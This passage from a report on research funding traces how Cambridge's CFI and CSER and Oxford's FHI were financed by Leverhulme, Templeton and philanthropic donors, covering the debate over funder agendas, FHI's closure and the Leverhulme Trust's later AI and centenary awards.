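The complaint about breadth has some basis in what the founders promised. In 2015, Ó hÉigeartaigh told readers who cared about AI risk that CFI's main concern would be making AI safe and beneficial. Under mid-range assumptions, only about a third of the Leverhulme money went to governance, and a smaller share went to technical safety. Readers who took the promise literally could fairly feel that the plan had not included literary studies.

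But the grant was never available for AI safety alone. The Trust awarded it for a new interdisciplinary field, in a competition where the alternatives included forensic science and materials design. Without a broad proposal, the £10 million would most likely have gone to another university for an unrelated subject, so the money spent on animal minds was not lost to AI safety. A stronger complaint is that the field had few researchers in 2016, and any who moved from AI risk to a neighbouring subject would have been hard to replace. Nobody seems to have shown that researchers made such a move at CFI, which also recruited people who had not worked on AI before.

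### Does Templeton money have an agenda?

Conventional funders can have firm beliefs, and scientists have argued for years about whether to accept money from the Templeton charities. Most of the argument concerns the John Templeton Foundation in Pennsylvania rather than the Templeton World Charity Foundation, which funded CSER, but both pursue Sir John Templeton's interest in science and spirituality.

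In 2014 the philosopher Daniel Dennett reviewed a book by Alfred Mele, who was directing a $4.4 million Templeton project on free will. Dennett praised the book but argued that readers should know when a funder had hoped for a study's result, even if the science was honest. His example was an impeccable study showing that bacon is healthy, paid for by a foundation for the advancement of bacon. He accepted that Templeton supports much excellent science without conditions, but worried that it uses the prestige of that science to make its theological and ideological projects look better. He had once asked a Templeton director why the foundation did not split into separate ones, and the director said it could but would not.

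Mele answered that he had never felt pressed to do anything that seemed wrong, and that he had held the position Dennett found convenient for Templeton long before he received its money. The biologist Jerry Coyne, who recounts the exchange on his website Why Evolution Is True, objects that a funder with an agenda doesn't need to pressure anyone if it can choose people who already agree. Over time, he argues, its choices bias the whole field, whereas a public body such as the US National Science Foundation judges only whether a project is likely to find something interesting.

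Coyne's argument is nearly the same as the one about technology donors in existential risk, with religion in place of longtermism. It fits the Templeton-funded conferences at Jesus College, Cambridge, where one topic was AI and the soul. It does not fit the grants to CSER, which the foundation filed outside its favoured subjects and whose published summaries contain nothing spiritual. Dennett's point about prestige fits CSER better, because a foundation that wants scientists to take it seriously benefits from supporting Martin Rees's centre, whatever the centre finds. This gives the centre a reason to think about which funders it associates with, but does not cast doubt on its research.

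The Templeton charities' later spending on AI has mostly followed their founder's interests. The University of Oxford announced the largest recent example there, a £1.6 million award from the John Templeton Foundation for a theological study of AI. The charities provide more money for AI than they did in 2015, but there is little sign that it was meant for research on the governance of very capable AI.

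### When the grants ended

Templeton's second grant to CSER ran out in November 2022. The centre's next large earmarked gift was the $1 million from the Future of Life Institute towards Matthew Connelly's five-year directorship. According to the institute, CSER could not have recruited him without it. So after a period with substantial conventional funding, CSER depended for its most senior post on the kind of donor that worried Cremer and Kemp. It had also received more than $200,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund by June 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*.

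In November 2023 Cambridge put CSER, CFI and the Centre for Human-Inspired AI into a new Institute for Technology and Humanity, with Stephen Cave of CFI as its first director. CSER's *Institute for Technology and Humanity launches in Cambridge* (2023) quotes the university's vice-chancellor, Deborah Prentice, presenting the institute as Cambridge's answer to the danger that technology might overwhelm human needs. CSER also reported that the next day the government announced £10 million for research on extreme risks, through a public research council. This was conventional funding for CSER's subject, though not for AI in particular.

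The centres have also gained more durable posts. In 2025 six assistant professors joined, two at each centre, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity. At CSER, Charlotte Hammer works on infectious disease, and Alexandru Marcoci studies how AI affects social and democratic institutions. At CFI, Dorian Peters works on ethical design and Lucius Caviola on the social science of AI. All six teach, so the university probably pays most of their salaries, partly from students' fees.

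An assistant professor may be freer than someone on either kind of grant, since no donor has to renew the post. But the job also requires time for lectures and admissions, and a centre that depends on tuition fees has to offer degrees that students want.

The institute's website listed 53 people in 2026 (Institute for Technology and Humanity's *People*). Of the 27 on its *Academic staff* page, 20 belong to CFI, five to the Centre for Human-Inspired AI and only two to CSER. CFI has clearly grown, since in 2015 its founders expected about ten postdoctoral researchers across all the partner universities. The 2026 staff include Ó hÉigeartaigh, a fellow supported by UKRI and Christoph Winter, an assistant professor of law and AI whose subject is AI governance.

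The figure for CSER is too low because the list omits Hammer and Marcoci. With them, the centre has at least four academics, compared with the full-time team of fourteen it once reported. None of the nine people whom CSER hired, or probably hired, for the Templeton projects is on the list. Some may still be there, since the list is incomplete, but few of the original posts seem to have survived. Sonja Amadae now directs CSER, so Connelly left the directorship well before his five years were up. It is unclear whether the institute's gift also pays for Amadae.

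Neither centre names a core funder for 2026 in its public staff pages, so the table combines what is known about each source.

| Source | Centre | Position in late 2026 | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leverhulme Trust, £10 million | CFI | At or near the end of its ten years | Conventional |
| Stiftung Mercator, €1.9 million | CFI | End date not established | Conventional |
| UKRI fellowship | CFI | One fellow on the 2026 staff list | Conventional |
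| Templeton World Charity Foundation, two grants | CSER | Ended in November 2022 | Conventional |
| Isaac Newton Trust | CSER | Due to end in 2024 | Conventional |
| Future of Life Institute, $1 million | CSER | Five years from July 2023 would end in mid-2028 | Field-aligned |
| University teaching posts | Both | Two new assistant professors at each centre in 2025 | The university itself |

CFI therefore now needs to replace its Leverhulme grant. If the Trust counted the ten years from the centre's opening in October 2016, the grant ended two months ago, but it may have counted from a later date, since the research posts were not due to start until April 2017. The Trust does not normally give follow-on grants. Cambridge's fundraising site presents both centres to possible donors, and CFI has a new executive director, Rachel Adams, who founded the Global Centre on AI Governance (Institute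 for Technology and Humanity's *Dr Rachel Adams*). Her appointment suggests that the university expects CFI to continue, and perhaps to do more on governance.

### Why FHI closed

FHI, by contrast, closed in April 2024 even though it had won one of the largest gifts in the field, from Open Philanthropy. It closed because its host faculty had stopped it from hiring and raising money and then let its last contracts lapse.

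People who knew FHI disagree about who was to blame. Many of its admirers blamed Oxford's bureaucracy. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had worked there as an administrator, agreed that the university had behaved very badly at times, but he didn't think it was much worse than one should expect from a very old institution with more than 10,000 employees. Nick Bostrom had chosen to base FHI at Oxford and had benefited from the university's reputation, especially in the early years. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought Bostrom should therefore have learned to work within its constraints or moved the institute elsewhere. He compared the final period to a failing marriage, in which each side saw everything the other did in the worst light. He had inside knowledge, though he was defending an approach he had followed at Cambridge.

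The comparison suggests that a centre's survival depended less on its type of funder than on its university. The Leverhulme scheme gave Cambridge a reason to care about CFI from the start, because the university had to choose the bid over all its others and then provide offices and support. Oxford had made a similar commitment to FHI through the Martin School, but the School's share of FHI's budget shrank as Open Philanthropy's grew. An institute that can support itself with outside money may neglect its university, and the university may feel it has little to lose if the institute closes. But this compares only two universities, and CFI has not yet had to operate without its main grant.

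FHI's closure also affected CFI. Bostrom had led its Oxford spoke. CFI now names only Imperial and Berkeley as its spokes.

### What the Leverhulme Trust funded next

The Trust has kept its centres scheme and most of its terms. Vignoles said in an announcement by Space Park Leicester that by 2025 the Trust had spent £100 million on ten centres in a decade and was about to spend £30 million on three more. The 2025 round favoured the arts, humanities and social sciences. The winning subjects were slavery in war, human life and AI, and how humanity can live in space.

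The AI centre is the Leverhulme Centre for Algorithmic Life at Durham. It has £10 million over ten years and partners in York, Edinburgh, Amsterdam and North Carolina. Its director, Louise Amoore, is a political geographer who has written on the ethics of machine learning and on security and borders. The centre will study how algorithms influence how people behave and think, and "even what it means to be human", according to Durham University's *Durham to launch Leverhulme Centre for Algorithmic Life* (2025). When it opened that October, Amoore said its themes included the new forms that images and language are taking (Durham University's *International research centre launches to explore impact of AI and algorithms* (2025)).

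Some of this may turn out to be AI governance research. Nehal Bhuta, a professor of international law, leads one of the research groups (University of Edinburgh, *Professor Nehal Bhuta to lead research cluster in £10 million Leverhulme Centre*, 2025). But the published plans are about technologies people already use, from social media to ChatGPT, and do not mention AI much more capable than today's, loss of control or catastrophe. The Durham centre is a successor to CFI's work on AI and society, but it would continue CFI's long-term work only by chance.

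The award does show that the Trust was still willing to fund AI research after creating CFI. In 2018 the rule against duplicating existing centres would have been a serious obstacle to a second AI centre. Either the trustees saw algorithmic life as a different subject, or they applied the rule less strictly once CFI was near the end of its grant. The Trust's chairman, Alan Jope, has since written that debates about living with AI need politics, sociology, economics and law (Leverhulme Trust). Wonkhe's *Research funding requires research capacity* lists areas to which earlier Leverhulme centres had contributed, including "ethical AI", the entry closest to CFI's work, but not long-term risk.

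In July 2025 the Trust announced an extra £100 million for its centenary, on top of its usual £120 million a year. Half will pay for five more research centres. Of the rest, £20 million is for at least 200 doctoral students, £20 million for researchers building their own teams, and £10 million for partnerships that support under-represented groups. None of it is reserved for AI. Vignoles told Times Higher Education that the Trust would let experts decide which questions were interesting and "fight it out in the competition".

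The new centres are therefore the most likely route to another large conventional grant for long-term AI governance. According to the University of Glasgow, the round opens in February 2027, and outline bids, which can be in any discipline, are due in June. A proposal would still have to avoid the Trust's exclusions, so it would need to look like a programme of scholarship and not a plan to change the law. Its own university would also have to select it first, and some universities are already well into that process. Glasgow's deadline for expressions of interest was 8 October 2026.
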